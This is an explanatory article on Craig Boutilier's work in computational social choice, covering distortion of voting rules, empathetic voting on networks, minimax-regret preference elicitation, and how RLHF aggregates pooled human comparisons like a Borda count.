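# Craig Boutilier's work on social choice and preference aggregation

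## What Boutilier's work on voting sets out to do, and what it assumes

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier approached this as an optimization problem. In his approach, each possible decision benefits each person by some amount, a vote gives only partial information about those amounts, and a good voting procedure loses as little of the total benefit as possible. Boutilier was a professor at the University of Toronto until he joined Google as a Principal Scientist in January 2015, according to the university's *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography*. Google Research's page *Craig Boutilier* still lists him in that post as of late 2026.

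Most of Boutilier's work on voting dates from 2010 to 2015. His closest collaborator was Tyler Lu. He supervised Lu's 2015 doctoral thesis and founded the company Granata Decision Systems with him. *Optimal social choice functions* (2015), written with Lu, Ioannis Caragiannis, Ariel Procaccia, Simi Haber and Or Sheffet, is the main statement of the approach. In 2020, Lu and Boutilier published a long journal version of the work on incomplete preferences, *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*.

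### One small election

Suppose five friends have to choose one outing from the park, the museum and the cinema. These three options are the alternatives (m = 3), and the friends are the voters (n = 5). Each voter's ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst. Three voters rank the park first, then the museum, then the cinema. The other two rank the museum first, then the cinema, then the park. Together, the five rankings form the preference profile.

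A voting rule takes the preference profile and returns a winner. Under plurality, the alternative with the most first places wins, so the park wins by three to two. The Borda count gives m−1 points for a first place, m−2 for a second, and so on down to 0. With three alternatives, these are 2, 1 and 0 points, and the museum wins with 7 points against 6 for the park and 2 for the cinema. Both are scoring rules, which give points for each position in a ranking and elect the alternative with the most points. They pick different winners here because plurality gives no points for second place, which is where all the park's supporters put the museum.

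A ranking leaves out how much a voter prefers one alternative to the next. Utilities include this information because they are numbers for how much the voter values each alternative. An alternative's social welfare is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. Here are two sets of utilities that the five friends might have, with ten points per person in each set.

| | Park | Museum | Cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
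| **Case A:** each of the three park supporters | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Case A: each of the two museum supporters | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Case A: social welfare | 18 | **28** | 4 |
| **Case B:** each of the three park supporters | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Case B: each of the two museum supporters | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Case B: social welfare | **27** | 15 | 8 |

The rankings are identical in both cases, but the museum is the better choice in case A and the park in case B. A rule that always returns the same winner for the same rankings must therefore make the wrong choice in at least one case. Researchers use a ratio called distortion to measure how much worse than the best option a rule's choice can be.

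### Two ways to judge a voting rule

The older way to judge a rule is by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. In the best-known result of this kind, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more alternatives, no method of turning every possible preference profile into a group ranking meets three mild-looking conditions at once. The method must follow unanimous preferences, it must order any two alternatives only by how voters order those two, and it must not always copy the same voter.

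Arrow used only people's rankings of the options because he held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The entry presents his theorem as showing what follows from that restriction. It notes that most theorists no longer see the result as a reason for despair and now study the trade-offs between imperfect procedures.

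Boutilier starts from the purpose of a decision. An early example is his work on consensus rankings, in which a group orders all the alternatives instead of only picking a winner. In *The Unavailable Candidate Model* (2010), Lu and Boutilier pointed out that researchers often don't explain what such a ranking is for. They proposed that if some alternatives might drop out after the vote, the group can use the ranking to choose from those that remain. Rankings can then be judged by how well they serve that purpose.

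Boutilier took this approach in large part because of where he expected voting methods to be used. In *Probabilistic and Utility-theoretic Models in Social Choice* (2011), he and Lu predicted that tools built for elections and public policy would increasingly be used in online systems, where decisions are frequent and each one matters little. In his 2012 invited talk, *Preference Elicitation and Preference Learning in Social Choice*, he concluded that such uses need "new models and decision criteria". He proposed asking voters a few questions, stopping if the result is close enough, and otherwise asking a few more.

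A choice can be called "close enough" only if there is a quantity that measures how close it is. A rule either satisfies an axiom or violates it, but an objective makes it possible to measure how far a choice falls short, say by 2%, and then decide whether closing the gap justifies asking people more questions.

The objective differs between parts of Boutilier's work. In the 2015 paper, it is the social welfare of voters' hidden utilities. In his work with Lu on incomplete preferences, it is the score that an ordinary voting rule would assign if all the rankings were known. Lu and Boutilier observe that most common rules already score alternatives, and they interpret the score as a form of "societal utility". They then choose the alternative whose worst possible shortfall in score is smallest, a criterion called minimax regret. They also use these scores to evaluate a slate, a set of alternatives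 from which each voter uses a favourite.

### Why ask for rankings at all

Boutilier and colleagues treat utilities as what matters, but they ask voters to rank the alternatives rather than rate each one on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 10, as in range voting. They think people are far more comfortable putting things in order. They cite behavioural economists who argue that people find it difficult to construct utilities, and a long record of work in psychology and decision analysis on how much effort it takes to give precise numbers. Past choices, such as purchases, also tend to show which alternatives people prefer but not how strongly.

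In the election above, a park supporter can easily report that she prefers the park to the museum. She would find it much harder to say whether her numbers are 6 and 4 or 9 and 1, but the best outing depends on those numbers. Even a full ranking can be too much to ask of voters. In the 2012 talk, Boutilier noted that rank-based voting is rare in practice, and attributed this to the mental effort, communication and money it requires.

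### Three premises and how well they hold up

Boutilier and colleagues assume that people have cardinal utilities (numbers that express strength of preference), that one person's utilities can be compared with another's, and that the goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's utilities. They acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds in every setting.

Cardinal utilities are usually justified by the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which measures the strength of a person's preferences by her attitude to gambles. A park supporter in case A would be indifferent between a certain trip to the museum and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the park and a one-third chance of the cinema, because two-thirds of 6 is 4. In case B, she would prefer the lottery whenever the chance of the park was above one in nine. Asking people about gambles can therefore, in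 principle, distinguish the two cases.

But her answers mix how much she likes the museum with how she feels about risk, and it is unclear whether she had a definite number in mind before anyone asked. The evidence that Boutilier and colleagues use to justify rankings strengthens that doubt, since people who struggle to construct a utility may not have a stable one to report. They reply that the premise holds at least approximately in e-commerce and computational economics, where most researchers already assume numerical valuations. This mainly shows that other researchers share the assumption. Their reply is more persuasive for purchases, where prices give some check on the numbers, than for a vote on public policy.

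Comparing utilities between people is harder to defend, because nothing voters do, including choosing between gambles, reveals the right scale for each person's utilities. If we multiply the three park supporters' utilities in case A by three, to 18, 12 and 0, their rankings and their answers about any lottery stay the same, but the park now wins on social welfare by 54 to 52.

Boutilier and colleagues concede that expected utility theory offers little foundation for comparing utilities between people, and again point to mechanism design, the study of rules such as auctions for participants with their own interests. Its best-known method for maximizing social welfare, the VCG mechanism, relies on payments, and money puts everyone on a common scale (though one that gives rich people's wishes more weight). In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Boutilier and his co-authors note that payments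 remove the problem in most of auction theory, but that recommender systems often cannot use them. They still assume that utilities are comparable because this makes optimization much easier, and admit that "it remains to be seen what one loses in terms of generality". The 2015 reply therefore draws its support from settings with money, while recommendation, one of the main applications Boutilier had in mind, often has no payments.

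For part of their analysis, Boutilier and colleagues assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, just as each person's points in the table above add up to ten. Otherwise, they explain, a voter with utility 1 for a single alternative would have twice the influence of a voter with utility ½ for another. The assumption gives voters equal influence, in the spirit of one person, one vote, but does not measure how much each voter cares about the outcome. A friend who barely minds where the group goes gets the same ten points as one who has looked forward to the afternoon all month.

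Maximizing the sum can leave some people with nothing. In case B, the park wins and both museum supporters get 0. A rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off voter would choose the museum, where nobody gets less than 1, but social welfare would be 12 points lower. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* acknowledges that maximizing the sum can produce wide disparities and that protecting the worst-off person can make many others much worse off. It also describes compromises, such as maximizing the sum while limiting how much any individual may lose relative to a baseline policy.

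The 2015 paper contains two replies. The first is that in recommendation, web search and product design, the aim is often just to generate as much benefit as possible. The second is that the sum is not essential to one part of the framework, where the designer has a sample of voters' full utilities and searches for the scoring rule that does best on it. Since those utilities are known, "best" could also mean best for the worst-off voter. Many of the paper's theorems, however, do depend on the sum and would not carry over.

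I think low stakes are a decent defence for a single afternoon's decision, but a weaker one when the same group votes regularly. If the five friends vote every weekend with the preferences of case B, and the rule maximizes the sum, they will go to the park every time. Outcomes even out over repeated votes only if tastes change or the rule takes account of who lost last time. Boutilier and colleagues also hope to support higher-stakes uses, including public policy and corporate decisions. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a later paper that Boutilier co-wrote, is more guarded. He and his co-authors recommend social choice for handling trade-offs but warn that it "cannot excuse system designers from making consequential normative choices", such as what people get to vote on.

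### What happens to equal weight when voters care about each other

So far, each voter's satisfaction has depended only on which alternative is chosen. But someone who mildly prefers the park may enjoy the museum more if her friends are happy there. In *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014) added this effect to the model and found that it changes how much each person's own preferences should count.

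In their model every voter divides one unit of concern between herself and the people she is connected to. In the "local" version, her utility for an alternative is the weighted average of her own intrinsic utility (what she would feel if she cared about nobody else) and that of her neighbours. Adding up everyone's utilities and collecting terms gives an ordinary weighted vote:

social welfare of a = Σ ωₖ × (voter k's intrinsic utility for a)

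The weight ωₖ is the total concern that voter k receives, including her own. In the "global" version, a voter cares about her neighbours' overall satisfaction, which depends on their neighbours' satisfaction, and so on around the network. Because voters' utilities then depend on one another, the weights come from solving a system of linear equations.

Their example has four voters and three alternatives, a, b and c, with Borda points as intrinsic utilities.

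| Voter | Ranking | Divides her concern | Weight, no empathy | Weight, local | Weight, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 0.4 self, 0.2 voter 2, 0.4 voter 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 2 | a, c, b | 0.2 self, 0.1 voter 1, 0.7 voter 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 3 | b, a, c | 0.2 self, 0.2 voter 1, 0.6 voter 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 4 | c, b, a | 0.8 self, 0.2 voter 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.36 |

Without empathy, a wins with 5 points to 4 for b and 3 for c. In the local version, voter 3 has the most influence because all four voters put some weight on her tastes (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.5), and her favourite, b, wins with 5.1 against 3.7 for a and 3.2 for c. In the global version, c wins with about 5.0 against 4.4 for b and 2.6 for a, even though two of the four voters rank it last. Voter 3's satisfaction now depends mostly on voter 4's, so most of the weight that others give voter 3 passes to voter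 4, who keeps most of it and ends up with 59% of the total.

The weights still add up to four in every version, because each voter has one unit to hand out, but the weight given to each person's own tastes becomes unequal. A voter who cares only about herself always keeps a weight of at least 1, while a voter who cares about others and gets no concern in return falls below 1. These weights are correct if the aim is to maximize people's actual satisfaction. Someone who sees equal weight as a matter of fairness could reasonably object that influence shifts from generous people to popular ones.

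In *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019) do not allow negative weights, which rules out envy and spite. In the global version of their model, every voter must also put some weight on herself. Otherwise, if two people cared only about each other, the equations would have infinitely many solutions, because any level of satisfaction the two shared would solve them. They also note that the framework could be used to maximize the welfare of the worst-off voter, with some new algorithms.

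Salehi-Abari and Boutilier measured the effect of ignoring empathy by simulating 1,000 voters on randomly generated networks, with five alternatives and random rankings. When voters were empathetic, a plain Borda count chose the wrong alternative in 58% of runs under the local version and 51% under the global one. The average loss was 28% and 22%, respectively, of the gap between the best and worst alternatives. These figures are large, but the voters in these runs put only a quarter of their concern on themselves. In a further test of the global version, raising that share to three quarters cut the average loss from 22% to 7%.

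The loss was also smaller when the rankings came from real ballots, cast in the Dublin West constituency in Ireland's 2002 general election. Ignoring empathy still changed the winner in 23% to 46% of runs, but the average loss was only about 1% to 3%, with occasional losses of up to 40%. I think giving voters like these equal weight would usually have led to little loss, even if they were very empathetic.

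The networks and the degrees of concern were simulated, and the paper describes tests on large data sets as critical to establishing that empathy of this form exists. The method also needs people to report what they would want if they were choosing only for themselves. If a voter had already adjusted her ranking to please her friends, she would have no way to signal this, and the weights would count her concern for them twice.

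## How much welfare is lost when a group chooses from rankings alone

In case B of the five friends' election, the park produces 1.8 times as much welfare as the museum. Distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006, is the highest such ratio that any utilities consistent with the rankings could produce:

distortion = largest possible value of (social welfare of the best alternative ÷ social welfare of the chosen alternative)

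A distortion of 1 means the choice is certain to be the best one, while a distortion of 3 means another choice might have given the group three times as much welfare. A rule's distortion is the highest distortion of its choice on any preference profile.

Boutilier and colleagues published their analysis in 2012 and a fuller version in 2015. They cover three situations, in which the designer of a voting rule knows nothing about voters' utilities, knows the probability distribution those utilities come from, or has a sample of them. They call the first the least practical and expect the third to have the most practical impact.

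### When nothing is known about the utilities

Suppose 100 voters choose among ten alternatives, and each voter's utilities add up to 1. Fifty voters rank a first, fifty rank b first, and the rule picks a. The voters who rank a first may be indifferent, valuing all ten alternatives at 1/10, while those who rank b first value b at 1 and everything else at 0. The welfare of a is then 50 × 1/10 = 5, and the welfare of b is 50 + 5 = 55, which is 11 times as much, so the rule's distortion is at least 11. Picking b instead doesn't help, because b's supporters could be the indifferent ones.

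Tossing a coin between a and b raises expected welfare to 30 in this case, and the ratio falls to 55/30, or about 1.8. For these rankings the ratio can never exceed 2, because every voter's favourite is a or b. No alternative can therefore have more welfare than a and b combined, and the coin toss produces half of that total on average. The guarantee only covers the average over many tosses, and any single toss can still pick the worse alternative.

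Rules that always choose a winner without randomness can do far worse than 11. Suppose each of the ten alternatives has ten first places, and plurality breaks the tie in favour of a. If a's ten supporters value all ten alternatives equally and nobody else values a at all, a's welfare is 1. If b's ten supporters value only b, and the other eighty voters split their utility equally between their own favourite and b, b's welfare is 51. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that the best possible distortion for such rules grows in proportion to m². The Borda count's distortion has no finite bound, because its winner can be everyone's second choice and everyone may value only their first.

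Boutilier and colleagues therefore study lotteries, which give each alternative a probability and draw the winner. They first prove that on some profiles no lottery can have a distortion below √m/3:

1. Divide the n voters into √m equal groups, each with a different favourite. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, some group's favourite, x, wins with probability at most 1/√m.
2. Suppose x's supporters value only x, and all other voters value every alternative at 1/m. The welfare of x is then between n/√m and 2n/√m, and every other alternative's is at most n/m.
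3. The lottery's expected welfare is at most (1/√m)(2n/√m) + n/m = 3n/m. Dividing n/√m by 3n/m gives √m/3.

With 100 alternatives, the bound is about 3.3. The rankings show that a tenth of the voters rank x first, but not that only those voters care.

To show how close a rule can get to this limit, the paper introduces the harmonic scoring rule, which gives 1/k points for position k (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). If a voter ranks an alternative in position k, the k−1 alternatives above it are worth at least as much to her, and all her utilities add up to 1, so its utility to her is at most 1/k. An alternative's welfare is therefore at most its harmonic score.

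The randomized version tosses a coin. On heads, it draws an alternative with probability proportional to its harmonic score. On tails, it draws one uniformly at random. All the scores together add up to at most n(ln m + 1), which leads to two cases for the best alternative:

- If its score is at least n√((ln m + 1)/m), the score-based draw picks it often enough. Its overall chance of winning is at least 1/(2√(m(ln m + 1))).
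- If its score is lower, its welfare must be low too. The uniform draw produces n/m on average and happens half the time, so expected welfare is at least n/(2m), which is not too far behind.

In both cases the distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)), or about 47 for 100 alternatives. That is far above 3.3 but still better than ignoring the ballots, since a purely uniform draw has a distortion of 100 if everyone values the same single alternative. With fewer than 15 alternatives, however, the formula gives a weaker guarantee than the uniform draw does. With five, for example, the formula gives 7.2 and the uniform draw gives 5.

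Boutilier and colleagues also construct a more complicated lottery whose distortion is of order √m · log* m. The term log* m is the number of times one takes the logarithm of m to reach 1 or less, and it stays below 6 for any realistic number of alternatives. This bound is tighter than the harmonic rule's only for extremely large m. The constants in the proof put it above 100 when m = 100, so the harmonic rule has the better guarantee at any practical size.

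In 2022, Ebadian and colleagues removed the log* factor with a lottery whose distortion is of order √m, which matches the lower bound. They borrowed a tool from the theory of electing fair committees. A rule that gives little weight to a large group's favourites can lose welfare if that group has the strongest preferences, so a lottery over representative committees protects total welfare as well as fairness. The harmonic rule still has the advantage that no voter can increase her expected utility by misreporting her ranking. No rule with that property can have distortion of a lower order than √(m log m).

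The 2022 paper also shows that these results depend on limiting each voter's utilities, though they don't have to add up to 1. With no limit, every rule's distortion grows at least in proportion to m, and choosing an alternative uniformly at random already achieves that. The new lottery has the same √m guarantee if each voter's favourite is instead worth exactly 1 and the total can vary.

### The best lottery for a particular set of ballots

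A rule's worst profile may never occur, so it is useful to know the best lottery for the ballots actually cast. Boutilier and colleagues proved that a computer can find this lottery efficiently by linear programming, the standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The lottery's probabilities and the worst-case utilities are both unknown, and the calculation multiplies them together, which makes the problem nonlinear. The proof replaces the search for the worst utilities with its dual, an equivalent linear problem in which those products don't appear.

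If the five friends choose the museum, the worst case is that the park's three supporters value only the park and the other two are indifferent, which gives a distortion of 5.5. If they choose the park, the worst case is that the museum's two supporters value only the museum and the other three are indifferent, which gives a distortion of 3. A lottery that picks the park 55% of the time and the museum 45% of the time has a distortion of 1.58.

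In all of these worst cases, each voter values some number of her top alternatives equally and the rest at zero. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, proved that this holds for every lottery and every profile, and used the result to build a much smaller linear program. With 1,000 voters and 60 alternatives, the 2015 program failed to finish within three hours on most kinds of simulated ballots, while the new one took under 150 seconds. They also calculated exact distortions for small elections, where formulas such as √m/3 are little help.

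| Number of alternatives | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any lottery | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Best lottery based on a scoring rule | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| Harmonic points, without the uniform draw | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Borda points | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| Plurality points | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Best scoring rule found without randomness | 3.00 | 5.50 | 8.33 | 11.42 |

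In the four rows between the first and last, an alternative's chance of winning is proportional to its points. With three to five alternatives, harmonic points do best among the familiar scoring rules and come close to the best possible lottery. Choosing a winner without a lottery at least doubles the worst-case loss, and with five alternatives it more than quadruples it. A group that dislikes leaving decisions to chance can use these figures to see how much welfare it might lose by avoiding a lottery.

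### When the distribution of utilities is known

The second model replaces the worst case with an average. Each voter's utilities come independently from the same probability distribution, which treats all alternatives alike, and they no longer need to add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the rule with the highest expected welfare is a scoring rule in which the points for position k equal the average utility of a voter's k-th choice. This is because a voter's ranking gives no information about an alternative except its position, and expected utilities add up across voters.

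If utilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average utilities of the first, second and later choices are evenly spaced. With three alternatives they are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Borda points also fall in equal steps, so Borda is the best possible rule in this model, even though its worst-case distortion is infinite. If people cared mostly about their first choice, the best points would be closer to plurality's.

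The two models can lead to different winners from the same ballots. Under the uniform distribution, the five friends should choose the museum, which has an expected welfare of 3, compared with 2.75 for the park. If they must name a winner outright and want to limit the worst case, they should choose the park, with a distortion of 3 rather than 5.5. Which model they should use depends on whether they trust the distribution or want protection against being wrong about it.

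Boutilier and colleagues themselves call this model unrealistic, with good reason. It assumes that each person's preferences are drawn independently from a distribution that treats alternatives alike. This makes every ranking equally likely, so no film or restaurant can be generally popular, and independence means that friends can't tend to have similar tastes.

### Learning a rule from data

In the third model, the designer has sample groups whose utilities are known in full and looks for the scoring rule with the highest average welfare on them. The utilities can follow any distribution, and voters' tastes may be related. A number of sample groups proportional to (m log m + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for the chosen rule to come within ε of the best scoring rule's expected welfare on new groups with probability 1−δ. Boutilier and colleagues also prove that a number proportional to (m + log(1/δ))/ε²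 is necessary, so the first number can't be reduced by much.

Finding the best rule for a given sample is harder. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best score on every sample. The researchers wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, which existing software can often solve at moderate size. With eight alternatives and 100 sample groups of 100 voters each, the solver ran for 23.6 hours and stopped at a solution proven to be within 1.5% of the optimum.

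They then measured actual losses using known utilities. In the first test, they drew 1,000 random profiles from the uniform distribution for each of several group sizes and numbers of alternatives. Under Borda, the average ratio of the best alternative's welfare to the winner's was below 1.01 in every setting, and the ratio never exceeded 1.1 for any profile.

The second test used ratings of jokes from the Jester website. The alternatives were the eight jokes with the most ratings, and the voters came from the 50,699 users who had rated all eight. The researchers learned a scoring rule from the sample groups, then tested it on 406 other groups of 100 users. The average ratio was below 1.009 for Borda, the harmonic rule and the learned rule, and 1.0113 for 3-approval, which gives one point to each of a voter's top three. The learned rule did slightly worse than Borda because it overfit its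 sample.

These losses are tiny compared with the worst-case figures because the worst cases require an unlikely combination, in which the winner's supporters are almost indifferent and the supporters of one other alternative care intensely. When strength of feeling is unrelated to which alternative people prefer, differences in strength largely average out in a group of 100.

The tests also make small losses easy to achieve. With 100 voters and eight alternatives, uniform utilities give the average alternative a welfare of about 50 and the best about 54. Choosing a winner at random would lose only about 8%, which makes a 1% loss look less impressive. In the Jester test, the researchers shifted the ratings from a scale of −10 to 10 to a scale of 0 to 20. Average ratings of 2 and 1 become 12 and 11, so their ratio falls from 2 to 1.09. Some shift is unavoidable because distortion requires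 nonnegative utilities, but the choice of zero is arbitrary.

Using ratings as utilities again assumes that one person's numbers are comparable with another's. The researchers also derived the rankings from the ratings instead of asking for them separately, and random groups of website users lack the blocs that real committees often have. Boutilier and colleagues call the results "merely suggestive". The evidence supports Borda or harmonic scoring for low-stakes choices among broadly similar options, but it is of little use for judging votes in which a minority has far more at stake than everyone else.

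Procaccia and other researchers brought this approach to the public with the voting website RoboVote, which Carnegie Mellon University announced in 2016. For subjective questions, such as where a group of friends should eat, the site used the 2015 paper's results to choose a single winner. To choose several alternatives, its designers minimized the largest possible difference in welfare instead of the largest ratio, because such rules did better in their tests. *Optimal Social Decision Making* (Shah 2017) put the combined users of RoboVote and its sister site Spliddit, which helps people divide goods and rent, at more than a hundred thousand.

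### Training AI systems on pooled comparisons

Developers of language models also have to combine many people's preferences without seeing their utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers from a model. The developers pool these choices and fit a single reward score to each answer, so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more often people are expected to choose the higher-scoring answer. They then train the model to produce answers with high scores while staying close to its original behaviour. Fitting the scores aggregates the preferences, because it treats everyone's choices as the noisy choices of one person.

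Siththaranjan and colleagues observed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the resulting scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count. The orders match because an option's Borda points count its pairwise wins. Among the five friends, the museum beats the park on two ballots and the cinema on all five, so it gets 7 points. If the friends compared every pair of outings, the museum would win 70% of its comparisons, the park 60% and the cinema 20%. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would rank the museum first, although three of the five friends prefer the park to the museum.

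Since Borda can have infinite distortion, this might seem alarming. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the outlook improves if people's choices are partly random. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With β = 5, a person picks x over y 62% of the time if they value x 0.1 more, and 99% of the time if they value it 1 more. The choices of nearly indifferent people partly cancel out, so the pooled data contain some information about strength of preference. Distortion therefore no longer has to grow with the number of alternatives.

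Some loss remains because, with β = 5, a utility gap of 1 moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50% as a gap of 0.1 does. Suppose one user in five values answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Then a and the other answers all win almost exactly half their comparisons, even though a's average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

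Gölz and colleagues turn this construction into a general limit. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many alternatives, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.5 for β = 5. Without the requirement to stay close to the original model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this limit, or about 6.4 for β = 5. For large β, RLHF's distortion without that requirement is at least roughly β.

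With that requirement, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. In one example, nearly all comparisons of answers a and b are against a third answer, c, so the scores for a and b mostly reflect how each does against c. The original model almost never produces c, and training can't change the model enough to make c likely. Training therefore has to favor a or b using scores that misrepresent them, and it favors the worse one. If the choice of which answers to pair up is correlated, the distortion may be unbounded for a given β.

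An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery beats in pairwise comparisons on average. It achieves the best possible bound with or without the restriction on which lotteries are permitted. This is a strong worst-case argument for NLHF, but the theorems assume a simplified setting with one prompt and unlimited data, and they don't measure how much welfare deployed models lose. RLHF's exponential loss depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

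Some users can get poor results even when the average is good. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the NLHF bound to many overlapping groups at once by letting the choice of answer depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served of six groups, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF and 1.12 for a uniform lottery.

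NLHF thus served its worst-off group less well than the untrained lottery did, even though it raised welfare across the whole population. Like the Jester test, this one uses rescaled ratings as utilities, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved share of the data. Reliable information about each user's groups is also necessary. If that information is unrelated to users' preferences, the worst-case bound is no better than for a single lottery.

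## Choosing a winner from incomplete preferences and deciding what to ask next

Most results on distortion assume that every voter ranks every alternative. Ranking ten alternatives takes each voter about 25 pairwise comparisons, even with an efficient sorting method. In *Incomplete Information and Communication in Voting*, Boutilier and Rosenschein (2016) survey ways to vote with less information and argue that asking for full rankings often burdens voters unnecessarily.

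Lu and Boutilier's *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (2011) proposed a method for choosing an alternative from the preferences voters have stated so far and for deciding which question to ask next. Researchers had already used its central idea, minimax regret, for decisions by a single person, but Lu and Boutilier were the first to apply it to voting.

### Why partial rankings are a problem

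Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, studied how many bits voters must send in the worst case, even if the organiser asks the best possible questions. With n voters and m alternatives, the number for the Borda count grows in proportion to nm log m, which is about as many bits as it takes to send every voter's full ranking. For plurality, it grows in proportion to n log m, since each voter names only one alternative.

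Instant-runoff voting falls in between. The alternative with the fewest first places drops out, its supporters' votes pass to their next choices, and this repeats until one alternative is left. The organiser has to ask a voter something new only when that voter's current favourite drops out. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, proved that this procedure's worst-case communication, of order n(log m)² bits, is the best possible. With 16 alternatives, and ignoring constants, instant-runoff voting needs 16 bits per voter, compared with 64 and 4 for the other two rules.

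Real elections are often easier than the worst case, but an organiser who stops questioning voters early still has to choose a winner. Before 2011, the main concepts for this situation were possible winners, which win under at least one completion of the partial profile, and necessary winners, which win under all of them.

Suppose three voters are using the Borda count to choose among a, b and c. Voter 1 ranks a first, b second and c third. Voter 2 has said only that she prefers b to a, and voter 3 hasn't said anything. Each alternative could still win, so all three are possible winners and none is a necessary winner. The two concepts therefore don't help the group choose among them.

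### Minimax regret

Lu and Boutilier compare the alternatives by how badly each choice could turn out. They use four quantities:

- The **regret** of x, once all rankings are known, is the winner's score minus x's score.
- The **pairwise max regret** of x against y is the largest possible value of y's score minus x's score, over all completions of the partial profile.
- The **max regret** of x is its largest pairwise max regret against any rival, or 0 if no rival can beat it.
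- The **minimax regret** is the smallest max regret that any alternative achieves.

This table shows the largest lead, in points, that each rival could have over the chosen alternative on each voter's ranking. A negative number means the rival must trail.

| Choice | Rival | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Pairwise max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | −1 | +2 | +2 | **3** |
| a | c | −2 | +2 | +2 | 2 |
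| b | a | +1 | −1 | +2 | **2** |
| b | c | −1 | +1 | +2 | **2** |
| c | a | +2 | +1 | +2 | **5** |
| c | b | +1 | +2 | +2 | **5** |

If the group picks a, for example, a falls furthest below b in score when voter 2 ranks c between b and a, and voter 3 ranks b first and a last. The max regrets are 3 for a, 2 for b and 5 for c, so the group should choose b. No other choice could score more than two points higher than b.

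The calculation is fast for Borda because scores add up across voters, so a computer can find the worst case for each voter's ranking separately. If a voter's answers show that she prefers the chosen alternative to the rival, the worst case puts as few alternatives as possible between them. Otherwise, it puts the rival as high and the chosen alternative as low as her answers allow.

Lu and Boutilier give efficient algorithms for all scoring rules and for maximin, Bucklin and the egalitarian rule. Maximin elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is best. Bucklin elects the alternative that is in the top k positions of more than half the rankings for the smallest k. The egalitarian rule elects the alternative whose worst position in any ranking is best. The algorithms run in time proportional to nm³ for scoring rules and the egalitarian rule, nm⁴ for maximin and nm⁵ for Bucklin.

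Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can compute an alternative's max regret under Copeland, which counts head-to-head wins, or ranked pairs, which builds a ranking from the largest head-to-head majorities down. Under both rules, it is hard even to check whether max regret is zero, which means that the alternative is certain to win or tie.

### Choosing the next question

If a max regret of 2 is too high, the group needs more information. Lu and Boutilier's method for getting it is called the current solution strategy. The organiser finds the alternative with the lowest max regret and its strongest rival, the one that could beat it by the most. For each voter, she then looks for the comparison whose answer could cut the rival's possible lead the most. She asks the most promising of these questions, recalculates and repeats.

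If a voter's order of the two contenders is unknown, the question to ask is which one she prefers. Otherwise, the useful questions are about other alternatives she might rank between them. For example, if she prefers the rival, learning that she ranks a third alternative below both contenders narrows the possible gap between the two.

In the example, the current choice is b, and a and c are equally strong rivals. Suppose the organiser starts with a. Voter 1's ranking is complete and voter 2 already prefers b to a, so the organiser asks voter 3 to compare a and b. If voter 3 prefers b, then a can no longer catch up, and c can finish at most one point ahead, so b's max regret falls to 1. The strongest rival is now c, so the organiser asks voter 2 to compare b and c. If voter 2 also prefers b, its max regret falls to 0. The organiser can then choose b as the winner without learning how voter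 2 orders a and c, or where voter 3 ranks c.

The first question would have been useful even if voter 3 had preferred a, because the best choice would then have switched to a, also with a max regret of 1. If the organiser had instead asked voter 3 to compare a with c, minimax regret would have stayed at 2 whatever the answer.

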